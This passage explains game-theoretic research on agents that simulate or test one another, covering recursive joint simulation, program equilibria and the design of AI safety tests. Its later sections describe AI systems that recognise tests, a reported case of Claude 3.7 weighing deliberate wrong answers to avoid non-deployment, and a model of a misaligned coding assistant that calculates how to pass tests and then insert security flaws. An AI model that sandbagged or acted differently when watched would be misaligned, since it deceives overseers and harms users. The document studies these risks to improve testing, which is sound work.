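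Kovařík and colleagues turn this into a proof that the weaker kind of simulation is sometimes the better one. They add two features to the partial-trust game. Either player can stay out at the start, which gives both of them −200. If they do play, Bob then has to protect what he has with one of three passwords. Let x be the difference between his payoff and −200. If Alice guesses the password she gains x + 1 and Bob loses the same amount, while a wrong guess costs her 2(x + 1). A blind guess is right one time in three, so she expects

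(x + 1)/3 − (2/3) × 2(x + 1) = −(x + 1),

and she leaves the account alone.

But if Alice can predict Bob's exact actions, she can pay to learn the password and leave him with −201. Bob then stays out with probability at least 1 − c, even though both players would be far better off if Alice walked out of the original game. If she can learn only probabilities, the password is secure and the partial-trust equilibrium is available. So neither kind of simulation is better in every game. This suggests that it could be worth limiting what a tool for inspecting AI agents reveals.

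### Solving these games

Unlike pure-strategy simulation, mixed-strategy simulation never removes an equilibrium of the base game. If Bob always sends the same robot, Alice already knows its probabilities in equilibrium, so she would be paying to learn nothing new. Walking out therefore remains an equilibrium in the partial-trust game, alongside the better one, and the paper largely leaves aside which one the players will reach.

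The simulation game is infinite, since Bob can choose any probabilities for his robot, but Kovařík and colleagues show that a finite number of robots is enough. They divide Bob's mixed strategies into regions within which Alice's response stays the same. Payoffs change linearly within each region, so Bob only needs to randomise between its corners. In the partial-trust game, this leaves only the robots that cooperate 88.2%, 71.4% and 0% of the time. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of actions, so the reduction makes the game solvable in principle, but not necessarily in reasonable time.

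Deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium better than all the old ones is NP-hard. This holds whether "better" means better for both players, for a particular one of them, for their total payoff or for the payoff of whoever is worse off. The proof combines two identical trust games with a third game built from a network, and the players get nothing if they choose different games. With simulation, there is always an equilibrium worth 1 − c to Alice and 1 to Bob, in which he picks one of the trust games at random and she simulates him to find out which. Without simulation, the players can get 1 each only if the network contains a certain pattern of connections, and otherwise they get 0. Deciding whether simulation helps therefore requires deciding whether the network contains that pattern, which is known to be hard.

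### Learning from samples

The paper leaves open exactly how hard it is to find a simulation equilibrium. It also leaves for future work games with several moves, games with private information, and simulation that yields only random samples of the simulated agent's behaviour. The last case is probably closest to practice. Someone testing a robot would run it repeatedly and count how often it cooperates, and they would need roughly 200 runs to tell, with reasonable confidence, a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time from one that cooperates 83.3% of the time. If the tester has to pay for each run, shading is harder to detect than the model assumes.

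Some older models include imperfect information of this kind. Solan and Yariv (2004) studied "games with espionage", in which a player pays for an unreliable signal about the other player's action. In the "oracle games" of Young and Belmonte (2020), the chance of learning the other player's action depends on how much the player pays.

A single sample can already restrain an agent that doesn't know when it is being tested. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, give the example of an AI agent that gets 1 for investing a user's assets and 3 for stealing them. The user first runs it once in simulation, and if it steals there, it never receives the assets and gets 0. If it steals with probability p whenever it faces the choice, it expects

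(1 − p)(1 + 2p).

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. With two test runs, the first factor becomes (1 − p)², and the agent does best by never stealing.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to repeated tests in several scenarios, such as a self-driving car in the city, on the highway and in bad weather. An agent that misbehaves with a fixed probability becomes exponentially less likely to pass as the number of tests grows. An agent that would like to misbehave in one scenario may also behave well there so that it is deployed and can misbehave in another.

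Finding the agent's best strategy is NP-hard in general. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on testing problems with more than about 100,000 positions. Regret matching, a method used in poker programs, took about seven minutes on a problem with four million positions, but it guarantees only a strategy that small changes would not noticeably improve. Tewolde and colleagues fix the tester's plan in advance, so their results don't show how hard it is to find an equilibrium when the tester also has to decide whether a test is worth running.

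## What if both players watch nested simulations and cannot tell whether they are in one?

When only one player can simulate the other, the Prisoner's Dilemma still ends in mutual defection. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies an arrangement that can produce cooperation, in which both players' agents watch the same simulation of their interaction before they act, and neither can tell whether it is in a simulation.

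### Why one simulation is not enough

Suppose a device runs Alice's and Bob's agents once in a simulated Prisoner's Dilemma and shows the result to the real agents. The simulated agents see no simulation. A real agent could follow a rule such as "cooperate if the other agent cooperated in the simulation".

But an agent that has watched a simulation knows that it is itself real. Its choice can no longer influence the other agent, so it defects whatever it has seen. The simulated agents then have no reason to cooperate either, since nothing they do will change what happens in reality. Mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to playing the game twice when only the second round counts.

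In recursive joint simulation, the simulated agents have the same device, and so do the agents in any simulation they watch. To stop the chain from going on forever, each simulation has a 1% chance of failing to start.

Suppose it agrees twice and then refuses. The agents in the inner simulation have to act immediately, having seen nothing. The agents in the outer simulation watch them and then act. The real agents watch both rounds and act last. With a 1% chance of refusal, there are on average 99 levels of simulation below reality.

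Only the real agents' actions determine the payoffs. A simulated agent, like the real one, wants a high payoff in the real world, but it can affect that payoff only through what the agents in the levels above it see. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, by contrast, Dr. Evil has to worry that he is a simulated copy who will be tortured unless he cooperates. Such a threat would not influence an agent that cares only about the real world.

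### Why this amounts to a repeated game

The main theorem is that recursive joint simulation is strategically equivalent to playing the base game over and over. Let p be the probability that the device agrees to run a simulation, here 0.99. The proof has three steps:

1. The agents in the deepest simulation act first, having seen nothing, so theirs is round one. The agents one level up have seen one round and play round two. Reality is the last round. This is the same order of play as in a repeated game of unknown length.
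2. Only the last round pays. There are exactly k rounds if the device agrees k − 1 times and then refuses, which has probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p). What the agents would do in round k therefore counts towards their expected payoff with that weight. At p = 0.99, the weights are 1% for round one, 0.99% for round two, about 0.98% for round three, and so on.
3. In the standard infinitely repeated game, every round pays, but each counts only p times as much as the one before. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, they are 1 − p, p(1 − p), p²(1 − p) and so on, the same as in step 2.

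Any given strategies therefore lead to the same expected payoffs in both games, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria. This holds for any finite base game and any number of players. The payoffs match only on average, because the whole payoff in joint simulation comes from one round, while in the repeated game it is spread over many.

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma now works as it does in a repeated game. Suppose both agents play "grim trigger", which means cooperating until they see a defection and defecting from then on. If neither deviates, each gets 3. If Bob's agent defects, it gets 5 if it is real, which has probability 1 − p. If it is simulated, every agent above it will defect, and the real Bob will get 1. Its expected payoff is

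5(1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p,

which is no more than 3 when p is at least 1/2. At p = 0.99 it is only 1.04. The punishment is credible too, because an agent that expects the other to defect at every level does best to defect as well.

### How likely is an agent to be real?

This calculation uses 1 − p as the agent's chance of being real. Kovařík and colleagues check that the agent would reach the same figure by reasoning from its own point of view. However many simulations it has watched, the agent should assign probability pⁿ(1 − p) to being n levels below reality. With p = 0.99, its chance of being real (n = 0) is 1%, whether it has watched 200 levels or none. The same formula gives the chance that a repeated game will last exactly n more rounds.

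Philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter wakes a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Some philosophers hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, others 1/3. The dispute arises because she may face the same situation twice without knowing it. This repetition does not occur in recursive joint simulation, because an agent that acts knows how many simulations it has watched, and only one level in the chain has watched exactly that many.

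Two of the three main methods for assigning these beliefs therefore give the same 1%. The third gives more weight to possibilities in which the agent acts fewer times, but it produces odd answers in ordinary repeated games too. If a coin toss decides whether a game lasts one round or two, a player in the first round would have to believe that the chance of a second round is only 1/3.

Here an agent cooperates because the other side may see what it does, so the argument for cooperating also avoids a dispute in decision theory. Some people argue that an agent should cooperate with a near-copy of itself because the copy will probably make the same choice, but this requires treating a choice as evidence of something it doesn't cause.

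### Fair and unfair outcomes

Because of this equivalence, the folk theorem for repeated games also applies here. It covers any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold that player down to. If the simulation probability is high enough, some equilibrium produces exactly those payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can hold the other down to a payoff of 1, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome, but so can many unfair outcomes.

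In one example from the paper, Bob's agent has to let Alice's agent exploit it whenever the number of simulations they have watched is divisible by 10. At p = 0.99, Alice's expected payoff is then about 3.2 and Bob's is about 2.7. Under a much harsher rule, where Bob's agent has to give in whenever that number ends in a digit from 0 to 5, Alice would expect about 4.2 and Bob about 1.2. Bob would still go along with it, because resisting would lead to permanent defection and a payoff close to 1. Mutual defection at every level is also an equilibrium.

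Kovařík and colleagues expect that in practice the device would usually leave everyone better off. Each player would have to hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and would presumably do so only if they expected to do better than in the original game. This is a good reason to expect that nobody ends up worse off, provided the players know in advance which equilibrium they will reach. Deals could still be lopsided, since Bob is better off with a payoff of 1.2 than with 1.

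In an earlier version of the paper, Kovařík and colleagues consider what happens if the agents themselves must agree to each simulation. They propose that the agents always agree and punish a refusal as they would a defection, so nobody gains by refusing. They conclude that the voluntary game is equivalent to the original one, but they show only that the old equilibria survive, and new ones might appear. In the newest version, they omit this analysis and note that an agent deciding whether to consent could face the same decision at many levels without knowing which one it is at, which would raise the Sleeping Beauty dispute again.

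### What if the number of simulations is fixed?

Simulations take time and money, so a real device could run only a limited number of them. The earlier version of the paper claimed that if the device always runs a fixed number of simulations, this is equivalent to an ordinary repeated game with a fixed number of rounds. That claim was too strong, because every round of an ordinary repeated game counts towards the players' payoffs, whereas here only the real round does, and the agents can recognise it by counting.

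The newest version, finalised in 2026, corrects the claim. With exactly three simulations, the four rounds have weights 0, 0, 0 and 1, and Kovařík and colleagues say that joint simulation "would not help at all". At most, the agents could use their simulated moves as a shared coin toss to choose between equilibria of the base game. The correction matters because in some games even ordinary repetition for a fixed number of rounds makes better outcomes possible.

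In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both versions lead to defection, as does a version in which each simulation might fail but the device never runs more than three. With an 80% chance of success each time, the weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. An agent that has watched three simulations knows it is real and defects. An agent that has watched two can foresee this and also defects, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. In other games, such a limit could still allow improvement because the earlier rounds have some weight.

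### What if each player simulates separately?

Joint simulation needs a device that everyone trusts. In Oesterheld's 2019 scheme, each program simulates the other on its own, but this fails with three players. If each program had a 1% chance of stopping and otherwise simulated both of the others, each simulation would start nearly two more on average, and the calculation would finish only about 1% of the time.

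*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program draw a random round number, then run all the programs, including itself, as if they were in earlier rounds. A program can set the round for the others because they take their random numbers as an input, which whoever runs them can choose. The round number falls with each level of simulation, so the process must end. The programs also need to store and reuse results, or the expected running time can be infinite.

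If all the programs draw on the same random numbers, they are always in the same round. Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for this case and describe their programs as, very roughly, a decentralised version of joint simulation.

Without shared randomness, the programs can sustain fewer outcomes, because one may detect a defection that another misses. In the paper's main example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. A single lawyer can't stop a defector, so the other two pirates can punish him only by hiring lawyers at the same time.

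With shared randomness, they can coordinate this. Without it, the first pirate can submit a program that defects three quarters of the time, with the other two programs detecting this independently of each other. Both therefore hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of cases, and the first pirate's expected payoff is more than 10.6 however they respond. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs that don't punish each other by running forever cannot sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness.

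The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem, because each player can punish the other without help. If Bob's program defects with probability q and Alice's responds by defecting independently with almost the same probability, his expected payoff is about 3 − q − q², so defecting lowers it.

A full folk theorem also holds without shared randomness when each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. In some other games, different programs do better. In one trust game, the first player's program runs the second player's program twice with fresh random numbers and sends the money only if the second program returns a fair share both times. The second player then does best by never cheating, like the AI agent whose user tests it twice before handing over any assets.

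### Can a simulation look exactly like reality?

Everything about recursive joint simulation depends on agents being unable to tell whether they are real. Kovařík and colleagues consider two objections.

One objection is that an agent could in principle always tell whether it is simulated, for example because a simulated mind would not be conscious and a real one would notice the difference. Kovařík and his co-authors reply that an AI agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, which could be identical in both cases. Even if conscious AI systems could somehow tell, developers already test many simpler agents that can't. They therefore suggest asking which agents can be simulated without being able to tell, and whether any of these is advanced enough for a given task but still simple enough to simulate convincingly.

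The other objection is that, in practice, a capable agent could always find some check that exposes the simulation. They take this more seriously, but give an example where they are confident that no check would work. Alice and Bob would each donate generously to a charity if the other did, but each fears that the other will hold back. They authorise a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and each gives her a program. Each program receives a list of numbers, the donations in the simulations below it, and outputs its own donation. Cecile runs the nested simulations and donates the amounts that the top-level programs output. If her computer is secure, no program can detect whether it is at the top.

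The example works because the programs receive almost no information about the outside world. If they had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build a convincing copy of the banks' systems. Kovařík and colleagues find it plausible that simulation gets sharply harder the more contact an agent has with the real world. They suggest that cryptography might replace Cecile, but this would not make the banks' systems easier to copy.

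The example also shows that recursive joint simulation might have only narrow uses. If Alice and Bob both trust Cecile, she could accept pledges that depend on each other, and the paper acknowledges that other methods exist. Kovařík has since called recursive joint simulation a fun philosophical idea that he doesn't expect to be useful in practice. It requires agents that can't recognise a simulation and players with enough goodwill to join an elaborate scheme, and he thinks such players could probably cooperate in some easier way.

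### Testing AI systems that know about tests

Safety testing raises the same problem, because a test is useful only if the AI system behaves in it as it would in real use. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that tests will stay informative only if their designers allow for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically. They also argue that game theory can help by making the reasoning behind a safety argument explicit enough to check.

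As evidence for the first claim, they point to Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. They also describe a test in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It considered giving wrong answers on purpose, but decided this was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly.

For the second claim, they model a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it never misbehaves, uses it 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and wants to insert security flaws. The value of passing depends on how such an assistant behaves:

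- **It misbehaves in a fixed 1% of tasks.** It would pass all the tests less than once in 20,000 attempts, so passing is very strong evidence of safety.
- **It can always recognise a test.** It behaves well in every test and misbehaves afterwards, so passing shows nothing about its intentions.
- **It can never recognise a test.** It chooses a probability p of misbehaving to maximise (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p, which gives p = 1/1,001. It then has about a 37% chance of passing, after which it inserts about 10 flaws.

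In the last case, an assistant that passes still has about a 27% chance of being misaligned. But testing greatly reduces the harm, because an assistant that recognised every test could have inserted 10,000 flaws.

The figure of 10 assumes that a misaligned assistant gains nothing from behaving well once deployed. The paper's formula implies that the assistant will essentially never misbehave if it values doing a task properly even a thousandth as much as inserting a flaw.

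More tests don't always help. If the assistant often enough sees clues that could appear only in real use, its best plan may be to behave well until it sees one, which lets it pass any number of tests. If it instead sees a different kind of clue, one that appears mostly in tests, a task without such a clue is probably real, so the assistant may misbehave there and risk being caught. Kovařík and colleagues also consider harm that the tester can't detect, which a misaligned assistant can cause even during testing. They warn against concluding from the simple model that enough tests can make the harm arbitrarily small.

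### Evaluation as one tool among several

In December 2025, Kovařík argued that evaluation should not be judged on its own, because people also rely on binding promises, reputation, repeated dealings, penalties and subsidies. He proposed measuring evaluation's value by how much it reduces the total cost of reaching a good outcome.

In his example, Alice wants Bob's robot to deliver a package, but Bob could gain 900 by having it steal the package. If Alice can't inspect the robot, Bob must be able to commit to giving up that 900, or Alice must credibly threaten revenge that would cost her 100,000. If she can inspect it for 100, she only needs to commit to spending that 100, for instance by paying a programmer in advance and showing Bob the receipt. Bob's best choice is then to supply an honest robot every time.

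The same promise would help in the Bobble example. If Alice could commit to simulating the AI every time, Bobble would always cooperate and she would get $18,000, compared with $16,250 in the equilibrium where she sometimes skips the simulation.

But committing to simulate the robot isn't enough if it can randomise unpredictably. In the simple trust game from the 2024 paper on randomisation, Bob would still send a robot that cooperates only 83.3% of the time, and Alice would lose the $2,000 she paid for the simulation. She would also have to commit to turning away a robot that randomises like this. This fits Kovařík's view that being able to commit to running an evaluation properly and acting on the result is particularly important.

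He also conjectures that evaluating strategic AI systems will often work only when the systems have something to gain from being evaluated, as a job interview works because the candidate wants the job. He expects accurate testing to become harder as systems become more intelligent. A smarter agent responds to more details of its situation, so a tester has to reproduce more of them, even with a perfect copy of the agent's code. In 2026 he continued with a series of posts on the limits of AI oversight.
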